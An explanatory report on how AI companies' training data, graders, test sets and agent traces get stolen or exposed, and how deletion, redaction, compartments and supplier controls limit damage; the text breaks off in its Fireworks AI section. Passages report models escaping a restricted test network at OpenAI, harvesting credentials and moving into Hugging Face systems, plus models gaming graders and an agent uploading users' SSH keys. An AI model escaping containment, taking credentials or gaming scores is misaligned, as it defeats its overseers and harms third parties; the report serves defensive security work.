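# Preventing the theft of AI companies' datasets and limiting the damage when one is stolen

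## The datasets AI companies hold and how they get out

AI companies train their models on some datasets and test them on others. These datasets include text from the web, exercises written by paid specialists, confidential test questions, and records of what users typed. Some cost millions of dollars to make but take only minutes to copy. Because a theft leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice it, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. Companies therefore need to make datasets hard to copy and prepare to limit the harm if a copy gets out.

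In computer security, exfiltration means copying data out of the place where its owner allows it to be. The term applies whether the copying is done by a foreign hacker, an employee with a memory stick or malicious software. A file left where strangers could reach it has not been exfiltrated unless someone copies it, though news reports often blur this distinction.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs trillions of words through the model and adjusts the weights to make it slightly better at predicting each next word. Later stages use far smaller and more carefully made datasets to teach the model to answer questions, write working code or carry out tasks. Fine-tuning trains an already capable model further on a small dataset, often so that it does one firm's work the way that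 firm wants.

### What the companies hold

Pretraining text is the bulkiest of these datasets. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one, about four characters of English) takes up some 60 terabytes. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that paying people to write each model's training text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, even with conservative assumptions about wages. Developers did not pay this because most of the text already existed, and a rival can collect much of it too. A thief therefore gains much less than the estimate suggests, mainly the work of filtering and cleaning, any licensed material, and a list of exactly what the company used, which would interest copyright holders. Copies tend to stay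 with the developer and its cloud provider because 60 terabytes is awkward to transfer.

Expert data is much smaller and costs far more per byte. It consists of the examples, ratings and graded tasks that people are paid to write for training a model. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on these workers, follows a writer who joined a project at Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits specialists and sells their output to AI developers. Several hundred people were inventing questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and reviewers then checked the result.

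Expert time is expensive. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. At the physicist's rate, a three-hour task costs $510 before checking. Ten thousand such tasks would cost about $5 million and, at 20 kilobytes each, would fit into 200 megabytes. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which draws on The Information's account of a financial document.

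The person who wrote the task, the reviewer, the labelling firm and the developer who bought the data can each hold a copy of it. Many people are involved. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), written by Mercor's chief executive, puts the company's network at more than five million experts. A thief gets data that is ready to train on, and can also learn from the criteria what the developer is trying to improve.

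Graders and training tasks are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a set of software tests or a second model that marks the work against written criteria. The task often runs inside an environment, such as a working imitation of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in this trade for the research organisation Epoch AI, were told that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, rarely, $20,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that imitation websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

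Two of the people Barber and Denain interviewed also said, independently, that a developer pays four to five times as much for tasks that the maker will sell to nobody else. Part of that premium compensates the seller for the customers it turns away, but it is still the closest thing to a market price for being the only holder of a dataset. A theft can wipe out that value even if every file remains intact. Models also find ways to get high scores without doing the task, and makers revise a grader many times before it resists this. Anyone who steals the finished grader skips that work.

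Private test sets are often the same product, questions with answers or graders, but the owner holds them back to measure models. They usually contain hundreds or a few thousand items, and the cost per item can be similar. Their value depends almost entirely on secrecy, because once the questions enter a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. A thief who trains on them can raise a model's score without improving the model, and the owner may not know that the test is no longer reliable. Even without theft, the questions are hard to keep secret, because testing a model that runs on another company's computers means sending that company the questions.

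Chat logs and agent traces cost almost nothing to make because they accumulate as people use the product. An agent trace records what an AI agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) read, wrote and ran during a session. It may contain source code, internal documents and passwords that the agent came across. The user, the application, any intermediary that forwards requests and the company that runs the model may each keep a copy.

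Developers also train on traces of successful work. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer this method, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and adding good examples to a training mix is easy. If that is right, stolen traces would help a trailing developer more than a leading one.

Customers' fine-tuning datasets are usually small, ranging from a few hundred examples to hundreds of thousands. They may cost a firm nothing extra if they come from old support tickets or contracts, or a great deal if experts write them. Foody says professional work needs two kinds of knowledge that models lack: how to do a task, and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. Fine-tuning data records the second kind. Both the customer and the company that does the fine-tuning have a copy. A competitor who obtained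 it would learn how the firm works, even without training a model.

### The ways out

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of a right to enter. A storage bucket is a named container for files at a cloud provider, which authorised people and programs can reach over the internet. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) explains that the customer names the bucket and sets its access rules, and that confidentiality depends on those rules, not on the defences around the company's own network. In many of the cases below, data gets out because someone gets hold of a credential or sets an access rule incorrectly.

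A thief with a stolen credential can read whatever its rightful holder could, because the storage system treats the request as legitimate. Thieves find credentials on infected laptops, in code published by mistake and, increasingly, in prompts and agent traces.

Attackers can collect credentials in bulk by tampering with software packages. AI companies build their systems from open-source packages, many of which install updates automatically. An attacker who gains control of one package can add a few lines of code that search each machine for keys and send them to the attacker, and the victims install that code themselves when they update. An attack that reaches a company through something it gets from outside is called a supply-chain attack, and Mercor suffered one in March 2026. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's own systems, as they did in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company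 that runs models for other firms.

Insiders are allowed to read the data but not to take it elsewhere. For expert data, insiders include thousands of short-term contractors who work at home on their own computers. The writer in 凤凰网's account had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software before starting, and managers never told the workers who the client was.

Some data gets out without a break-in because someone left the storage open. A trained model can also repeat passages of its training data to a user who prompts it in the right way, even if nobody has accessed the stored files.

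One leak often leads to another. Security Affairs' *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet* describes the usual chain: a stranger finds a settings file in an open bucket, the file contains the password to a database, and the database contains customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords. The stranger unscrambles some of the passwords, and because people reuse passwords, a few also work on the customers' email accounts.

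### Open storage: three cases

A file is exposed if a stranger could have copied it, but often only an access log can show whether anyone did. Owners don't always keep one, so many exposures end without a clear answer. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that on Microsoft's Azure cloud, owners who wanted a log of who used a sharing link had to turn on logging for each storage account and pay extra.

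The best-documented example comes from Microsoft. In July 2020 its AI researchers published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a download link. The link contained a token, a signed piece of text that gave access to anyone who had it. Whoever creates such a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. This one let the holder read, change and delete files across the whole storage account, and after a renewal in 2021 it was due to expire in 2051. The token exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An administrator who inspected the account would have thought it was private, because Azure kept no record that the token existed.

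The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days after learning of it. Microsoft (2023) stated that the link had exposed no customer data. It also acknowledged that its own scanner had already detected the link but that the finding had been marked as a false positive. Neither company reported that anyone else had used the link. The models were meant to be public, and the damage came from other data stored in the same account.

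Scale AI, a labelling firm, routinely shared work documents through open links. In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed 85 of the firm's Google Docs, thousands of pages that anyone with the link could read and in some cases edit. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) lists at least seven confidential Google manuals on the weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, audio clips used to train Meta's chatbot to speak, and 700 prompts from one xAI project. Other files gave contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Scale AI disabled public sharing and began an investigation. GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* (2025) reported no evidence of a breach, so this too counts as an exposure.

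The largest of the three by number of files came to light in October 2026. 302.ai is a middleman that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found one of the company's buckets open to the public, with 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. All but roughly half a terabyte was images, video and audio. The remainder held the most sensitive text: more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and over 26,000 archives of conversations and attached files. 302.ai took the data offline after the researchers wrote to it. The researchers found no sign of a malicious download, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders cannot normally see a bucket's access log.

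Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing false passwords, keys and addresses that existed nowhere else, to see whether anyone would use them. Strangers did, which proved that somebody had read the prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) traces the thefts to break-ins at three companies that run models. None of the three knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the earliest intrusion dated back to mid-July.

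### How datasets differ from model weights

Much of the thinking about security at AI companies concerns the theft of model weights, and some of it applies poorly to datasets. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is ten thousand times the size of the 200-megabyte collection of expert tasks described above, so a limit on outgoing traffic that would delay the theft of the weights for days would let the tasks through in seconds. Weights can also stay on a few closely guarded machines, whereas expert data has to be accessible to the people who read and correct it. A good dataset can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because it can be used to train any number of later models, while newer models overtake the stolen one.

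Datasets also lose their value at very different speeds. A private test set can be worthless the day it leaks. Training tasks become less useful as models improve, and one person whom Barber and Denain interviewed would drop a task once the model solved it about 70 percent of the time. A password in an agent trace is useless to a thief as soon as its owner changes it, but a date of birth in a chat log stays useful because it can't be changed.

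### Who is harmed

When someone steals a dataset, the company that owns it loses its head start and the exclusivity it paid for, and its competitors may learn what it is working on. This harm is commercial, and the company can repair some of it with new work.

A supplier's mistakes can expose its customers' data. Scale AI's practices left Google's manuals on Bard's failings exposed. A sex doll maker that used 302.ai for customer support had its buyers' conversations exposed, which the buyers presumably wanted kept private. Customers can change their passwords and switch suppliers if someone tells them in time.

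The people described in the data are the least able to protect themselves. The contractors in Scale AI's spreadsheets did not choose where the firm kept its judgments of them, and a person who typed a home address into a support chatbot had probably never heard of 302.ai. A company cannot restore their privacy after a theft, so it protects them best by not having their records in the first place.

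## Keeping less data and dividing what is kept

A thief can take only what a company has kept, and a stolen account opens only the files its owner could read. A company can therefore limit a future theft without knowing who the thief will be or how the break-in will happen. It first lists every copy of its data and ranks the copies by the harm their theft would do. It then deletes the copies nobody needs, strips passwords and keys from the rest, and divides what remains so that no ordinary account can reach much of it. This order saves labour because nobody has to clean or guard a deleted file. Stripping out secrets is the only step that can't wait until the earlier ones are finished, because new agent traces arrive every day.

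### Listing the copies and ranking them

Most copies of a dataset are hard to recognise as datasets. A batch of expert tasks arrives as a file from the supplier. An engineer cleans it, a program converts it into tokens for training, a few researchers paste samples into their notebooks, and the backup system copies all of these every night. If a program crashes while sending a request, the crash report may contain the request and the key that authorised it. Staff can list only the copies they remember. The company can find others by checking storage bills, permission lists and supplier contracts, and by searching all its storage for a few distinctive sentences from the dataset. An inventory of Microsoft's exposed storage account would have shown that it held the employees' backups as well as the public models.

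The list should record each copy's location, purpose and deletion date, the person responsible for it, the accounts that can read it, and the original it came from. Software can collect much of this information. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA, CISA and FBI with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a signed log of how data moves through an AI system. The agencies recommend the log mainly to protect against tampering, but it also shows where copies went. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) also recommends an inventory. It advises checking for confidential material before any training, because information is hard to remove from a trained model.

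The agencies also tell owners to classify data by sensitivity and protect each class accordingly. Size is a poor guide to sensitivity. 302.ai's terabytes of data, for example, were mostly harmless. Owners can judge sensitivity better by asking what the data would cost to recreate, how much of its value depends on nobody else having it, whom its theft would hurt outside the company, and what else it would let a thief access. Private test sets and chat logs rank high by these measures. Agent traces may belong at the top, even though they are cheap to produce, because a password in one of them can give access to other datasets.

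A thief can also use traces to learn how an agent does its work. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested several ways of learning an agent's private procedures from its traces, without the files that contained those procedures. On their measure of how much of a skill carried over, scores for unprotected traces ranged from 44.7 to 67.1 percent.

A copy of a dataset should be classified at the level of its most sensitive item, and the same applies to data derived from it. The agencies would generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its inputs. Practice questions that a model writes from confidential contracts therefore need as much protection as the contracts.

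### Deleting data and collecting less of it

A company does not have to delete data it never collected. In July 2026, a researcher recorded the outgoing traffic of xAI's coding agent, Grok Build. Hyrax's *Grok Build's SSH Key Theft* (2026) reports that the agent was uploading whole code repositories to a storage bucket named for session traces, regardless of which files the model was reading. The uploads included SSH keys, which let anyone who has them log in to other machines. Whatever xAI wanted the traces for, it was storing secrets that a thief could use against its customers.

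For data that does have a use, the simplest rule is a deletion date that takes effect unless somebody gives a reason to extend it. If traces arrive at a steady rate, a company that deletes them after 30 days has about a twelfth as many to lose as one that keeps them for a year. The company can delete training tasks once its models solve them too reliably to learn from them. Researchers may want to repeat an old experiment, and lawyers may have to preserve records for a court case. Both are good reasons to extend the date for particular files, which the company can move to storage that few people can access.

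The three agencies recommend storing training data, where feasible, in a database that accepts additions but no changes, so that nobody can tamper with the record. This conflicts with deleting older material, which they acknowledge owners may need to do. A company can protect the record and still delete data by keeping a log entry for each file and deleting the file's contents. The entry holds the file's source, a date and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash can later confirm that some file is identical to the deleted one, but nobody can rebuild a long document from it.

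Deleting a file often leaves its data on the disk until something else overwrites it. Before a company reuses or scraps a drive, the agencies advise it to overwrite the drive, use the drive's own erase command, or destroy the key if the data was encrypted. Destroying the key suits rented cloud storage, where the customer has no physical access to the disk. It also makes every backup encrypted with the same key unreadable. None of these methods removes the copies that suppliers hold or whatever a trained model has memorised.

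### Keeping passwords and keys out of agent traces

An agent that works on a company's systems usually handles the company's credentials, so a full trace of the session contains them too. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched all 45 coding-agent sessions on one developer's computer and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 sessions and 1,326 separate records. The developer had typed only 44 of those records. The other 97 percent were the agent's own messages and its instructions to its tools, so a key pasted once can appear in a trace many times.

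A much larger survey, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), scanned 230,935 sessions of a security-testing agent and found pasted credentials in 1,059, or 0.46 percent, a much smaller share. However, that scan counted what users had pasted into their prompts, where Khan and Kumar K S found only one match in thirty. One developer's habits are also a weak basis for a general rate, so the share of traces containing a secret could be far from either figure. Mayoral-Vilches also found internal machine names, bucket names and similar details in 1,758 sessions, which would help an intruder find their way around. A scanner that looks only for keys would miss them.

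Repeated secrets also create a risk if the company trains on its traces. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that secrets in collected traces can enter training data, and that models reproduce repeated strings far more readily than rare ones. One GitHub token in Mayoral-Vilches's collection appears 1,023 times.

A company can remove secrets from traces as it records them or scan for them later. A filter at capture reads each record before the program writes it to disk and replaces any secret with a label such as "key removed", so the secret never reaches the trace, the backups or a supplier. A scan of stored traces can be repeated whenever somebody improves the rules, but until it runs, every copy contains the secret, and a thief may take one first. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the thief who copied the coding company's traces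 in 2026 got into further systems with credentials from traces that were mostly a year old.

Khan and Kumar K S built a filter that runs as data is captured. It discards all prompts, messages and file contents and keeps only a record of which actions took place. A scan of its output found no credentials, but because the filter discards all that content, the result is little evidence of how well filters recognise secrets. The record is good for checking an agent's work, but it could not be used to train a model to write code.

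A filter that preserves the text has to recognise the keys in it. Most tools, whether they run at capture or later, look for patterns such as a known prefix followed by a fixed number of characters. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested scanners on generated keys placed in different surroundings. The widely used scanner Gitleaks recognised nine types of key but missed six of them whenever a comma or closing bracket came next, because its rules list the characters that may follow a key and omit these. It also missed keys in the middle of a web address. TruffleHog, another common scanner, didn't have this weakness, but it recognised only six of ten types when a key stood alone, and it found 83 percent of keys in a realistic settings file.

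These gaps matter in practice. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found many tokens in the code of applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, even though the site scans for them with TruffleHog. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent sessions, redacts every file before completing the record and then scans the result again. Its published list of what its patterns miss includes passwords, several cloud providers' keys and personal data in general.

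Suppose a company stores 10,000 traces, 0.46 percent of them contain a credential, and its scanner finds 83 percent of those. Removing the credentials it finds would cut the number of affected traces from 46 to about eight, which is a good reduction, but a thief may need only one credential.

False alarms are the other difficulty. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular code repositories. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), filters flagged 209 chatbot conversations as likely to contain secrets, and manual review found real secrets in 111. Some of those keys still worked. A person can review the doubtful cases after a later scan. A filter at capture runs without that review, so it either lets a doubtful string through or destroys text that may be harmless.

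During capture, the program that runs the agent often has the exact passwords and keys it gave the agent, so it can search for those strings instead of using a pattern list to guess what a password looks like. But if a stored value is also an ordinary word or number, the search will match unrelated text too. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that agents had replaced such values with a redaction mark in code unrelated to the secret.

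Where possible, it is better never to show the agent the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that keeps the key hidden. The agent asks for a service by name, and trusted software outside the agent's reach adds the key as the request leaves, but only if the request is going to the right address. In 16 checks, the key never appeared anywhere the agent could look. The test was small and the testers work for the company that sells the vault, but the principle is sound, because a key the agent never saw can't end up in its trace. The vault doesn't protect keys that users paste into prompts, and an agent that can't see the key can still use the service to do damage.

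These methods work best together. The vault handles keys that a company issues itself, a filter at capture removes known values, and repeated scans search for whatever users have pasted. When a scan finds a key, the key's owner should replace it as well as delete it, because the scan may have missed other copies.

Removing names and customer numbers is harder, because engineers need some of them. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a repair program traces of 210 faulty runs, some of which had returned the wrong customer's records. The program handled all 210 correctly with the full traces, but only 140 after ordinary pattern-based redaction, because the traces no longer showed whose records were whose. The redaction also left encoded email addresses in place, and an attacker who decoded them could single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs. Replacing identifiers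 with consistent pseudonyms preserved all the repairs.

### Dividing what remains

A compartment is a part of the data with its own access list, so access to one compartment doesn't give access to another. Companies can divide data by project, stage or role. Dividing by project keeps the legal tasks for one model apart from the coding tasks for another. Dividing by stage separates raw submissions, reviewed tasks, finished training sets and private tests. Ten projects with these four stages each would make 40 compartments. The people who pay contributors need their names, but the people who train the model don't, and keeping the test questions from the people who train the model also protects the test. Dividing by role gives people in the same project different rights. For example, a contributor sees one task at a time, a researcher can read a sample, and an engineer can start a training run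 without opening the files.

Access lists grow because people keep their old rights when they change projects, and nobody complains about having too much access. To prevent this, every right should have an end date, such as the end of the project or 90 days away, after which the holder has to ask again. Administrators can go further and have no standing right to read data, only a right to request access for a few hours. Keys and links should also expire. Microsoft's exposed token would have been far less dangerous if it had expired after a week.

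A company can let employees read a few files on their own but require a second person's approval to copy thousands. The person who wants a bulk export states what will leave, where it will go and why, and a colleague who knows the data approves or refuses. Kenney and colleagues list bulk export among the actions that need human approval when an agent proposes them. A written policy won't stop a thief, so the storage system has to enforce the rule by issuing a temporary credential only after the colleague approves. It also has to add up small requests, or somebody could copy a whole dataset in pieces without approval. The check weakens when a colleague approves so many routine exports, say 30 a week, that they stop reading the requests.

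People who need to see data but don't need a copy of the file can work in a remote workspace, where the data stays on the company's computer and their own computer receives only an image of the screen. The company turns off downloading, printing and copying to the local machine. Someone could still photograph the screen, but this is slow for a large dataset. If an expert task fills eight screens and each photograph takes five seconds, photographing 10,000 tasks would take 111 hours. A private test of 500 one-screen questions would take about 40 minutes, so view-only access does little to protect a small test set.

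### A worked example

Imagine a company with 40 compartments of equal size and 400 accounts. Of these, 390 belong to ordinary staff and reach two compartments each, and 10 belong to administrators and reach all 40. A thief steals one account at random. The average share of the data exposed is

(390 × 2 + 10 × 40) ÷ (400 × 40) = 1,180 ÷ 16,000 = 7.4%.

Without compartments it would be 100 percent. The administrators are one account in 40, yet they contribute 400 of the 1,180, a third of the total. Small changes to the rules move the average a good deal, in both directions:

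| Arrangement | Average share exposed by one stolen account |
|---|---|
| As described above | 7.4% |
| Five administrators, with the other five made ordinary staff | 6.2% |
| Administrators reach everything one day in ten and two compartments otherwise | 5.2% |
| Ordinary staff reach one compartment | 4.9% |
| 20 ordinary staff can also read a merged copy of all the data | 12.1% |
| 40 ordinary staff can read a file containing a key to everything | 16.9% |
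| Ordinary staff have changed projects six times and kept all their old rights | 36.6% |

Expiring access helps more than any other measure in the table, because it prevents the case in the last row. Compartments also strengthen two-person approval. If both approvers must have access to the relevant compartment, a thief who holds two random ordinary accounts could approve an export only if the accounts shared a compartment, which would happen about one time in ten.

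The average combines 39 cases out of 40 in which the thief gets 5 percent of the data with one in which the thief gets all of it. A competent thief doesn't choose at random and will look for an administrator. Thieves also steal accounts in batches. Dividing the data limits the damage from a single stolen account well, but it can't contain a thief who keeps collecting accounts. With ten random accounts, the chance that at least one belongs to an administrator is 23 percent, and the average exposure rises to 54 percent if people's compartments are unrelated to one another.

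### What division costs, and OpenAI's version of it

OpenAI reportedly tightened limits on what its staff could access in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites the Financial Times, which spoke to unnamed people close to the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", which limited staff to projects for which they had clearance. People working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the company developed sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments, and that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

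These accounts describe OpenAI in mid-2025 and don't show what its staff can access in December 2026. A 2026 incident concerns the barriers between its machines. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with restricted network access. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that the models broke out through a flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, then moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with an internet connection. The incident doesn't show what staff were cleared to access, but it does show that the research machines had connections an intruder could follow.

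Restricting access plausibly slows collaboration. If each of the 390 staff in the example asked for extra access five times a year and lost half a working day each time, the company would lose 975 working days a year, more than the work of four full-time employees. The company can reduce this loss by letting project leads grant routine requests within minutes and saving careful review for the data that would do the most harm if stolen.

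Dividing data also causes losses that can't be counted in days. A researcher who can't see that another team has already bought similar tasks may buy them again, or may miss the example that explains why a model fails. NSA, CISA and FBI also advise owners to remove duplicates and to check that training and test data don't overlap, and both jobs require comparing data across compartments. Comparing hashes finds exact copies without showing anyone the text, but it misses reworded test questions because their hashes differ. Finding reworded questions takes a program that can read the data in both compartments.

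### How division fails

Programs that copy backups, search for duplicates and feed training runs read across compartments using service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. Engineers tend to give one such account access to everything, because a missing permission can stop a job in the middle of the night. The account's key is then stored in a settings file that dozens of people can open, so each of them can in effect read all the data. In the worked example, 40 people with this access more than double the average exposure.

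*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that in October 2026 somebody used Fireworks AI's internal credentials to read keys and tokens stored in a number of customers' accounts. The accounts were separate from one another, but the company's own credentials worked across them. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test did something similar at Hugging Face. They took over a machine that processes datasets, collected the credentials on it and used them to move into other groups of machines. Rapid7 advises giving such machines only the rights they need and keeping broad credentials off them. In practice, each job gets its own account, which can read only that job's input and stops working when the job ends.

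Forgotten copies are a problem that is harder to notice. An access list protects the place where text is stored, so a copy saved elsewhere loses that protection. For example, a researcher might save a sample to a shared folder to show a colleague, and the sample stays there after the project ends, where half the company can read it. Backups often put all 40 compartments behind one password. The company therefore has to repeat the search for copies every few months, give new copies the same access list as the original, and have temporary folders emptied automatically.

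Training combines data from separate compartments into one set, which undoes the division. The merged set should be protected as strictly as its most sensitive part, yet it often ends up on fast shared storage that many people can read. It is safer to store only a list of which items to take from each compartment. A service account then assembles the set when a run starts and deletes it when the run ends. This adds some preparation time to each run, and engineers who want to inspect the exact mixture must request it.

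A trained model is also a form of merged copy, because it can repeat what it learned to anyone allowed to use it. Norris and colleagues imagine an intern who claims to be a board member and gets a company's internal AI tool to list the firms the company may buy. They advise companies to let employees use a model only if those employees could normally see all the data it was trained on. A company can follow that rule for a tool trained on its own contracts or personnel files, but a developer that sells its model to the public can't. The developer has to keep anything its customers must never read out of the training set.

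## Suppliers: labelling firms, model hosts and software packages

A supplier is an outside firm that makes, stores or processes data for an AI company, or whose software the company runs. An AI company can delete old files, divide up the rest and restrict access to them on its own systems, but these measures don't cover the copies its suppliers hold. Those suppliers have their own suppliers, which the company may not know about. Thieves exploited these connections in two major cases in 2026. In March they reached Mercor, which makes expert data, through a free software package. In October they reached data belonging to Uber, Cursor and Notion through Fireworks AI.

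### From a tampered scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's makers publish each version through an automated build system that tests the code, scans it for security flaws and uploads the result. For the scan, they used Trivy, another free tool.

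A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with the scanner Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's CEO and CTO, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed three weaknesses in their build system. The system didn't require a particular version of Trivy, so it ran the tampered one. All its steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the publishing credentials even though it didn't need them. The credentials stored there were also long-lived.

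LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names the two tampered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both contained code that searched a machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (named settings that programs read, where companies often keep keys). The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a site whose name resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the package. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

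The tampering with LiteLLM took place on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's makers put it at 10:39 UTC that day, and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) gives the same date for the intruder's first access. The Next Web and a lawsuit it describes give 27 March, which is probably the date for another package. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign reached PyPI on 24 and 27 March and compromised LiteLLM and telnyx, a package for telephone services.

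LiteLLM's makers say the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. LiteLLM has 17.5 million installations a week, or about 1,740 a minute, which makes only 69,000 in 40 minutes. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes it makes about 264,000, and 119,000 is 45 percent of that. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was newest.

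The theft could have gone on longer. Trend Micro reports that people noticed the malicious code because a bug made it start new processes in an endless loop, which crashed the machines running it.

### What the thieves took from Mercor

Mercor told its contractors that the malicious code had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. It didn't explain which stolen credentials gave access to which systems. If the intruder entered on 24 March, as Mercor says, one of Mercor's machines had probably installed a tampered version within hours of its release.

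On 30 March the extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes from Mercor. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor confirmed the attack to Nolan but didn't answer questions about the gang's claims.

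Mercor finished its investigation in June and reported that the breach had affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that the effect on customers' information was also very limited (Mercor, 2026). OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions, one of which alleges that the breach exposed the information of more than 40,000 people. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8 percent of five million.

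It is unclear how much expert data the thieves got. None of the three categories in the claimed four terabytes is training data, but this is weak reassurance. Expert tasks are so small that the 211-gigabyte database alone could have held a thousand collections of 10,000 tasks. The source code and support tickets could also reveal what customers had asked for, even if the thieves got no finished tasks.

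The thieves allegedly offered the data for $1 million without exclusive rights, so they could sell it again. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, compares this price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor paid its contractors every day. If the files contained work from many projects, a buyer would have paid a tiny fraction of what that work cost to produce. Kannegieter expected developers trailing the leading laboratories, especially in China, to try to obtain the data.

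It is not publicly known whether any AI laboratory bought the data stolen from Mercor and trained on it. The anonymous *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* analyses two small sample files that Lapsus$ supposedly shared after Mercor had allegedly paid a ransom. If that account is right, some of the data was still circulating after the payment, but an anonymous document is poor evidence that Mercor paid. The document also gives no evidence that a laboratory trained on the data. A laboratory that did would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that none did.

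Mercor's customers reacted to the breach in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment when The Next Web published its account on 4 April. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor wrote in June that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as one.

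The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's sales. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the company's annualized revenue grew from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Customers therefore can't rely on the threat of lost business to make suppliers careful. They have to put their requirements in the contract and check that suppliers meet them.

### From Fireworks to three of its customers

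Fireworks AI runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. Customers can send requests to a model, or upload datasets for Fireworks to process or use in training. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables containing customers' keys from the customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs.

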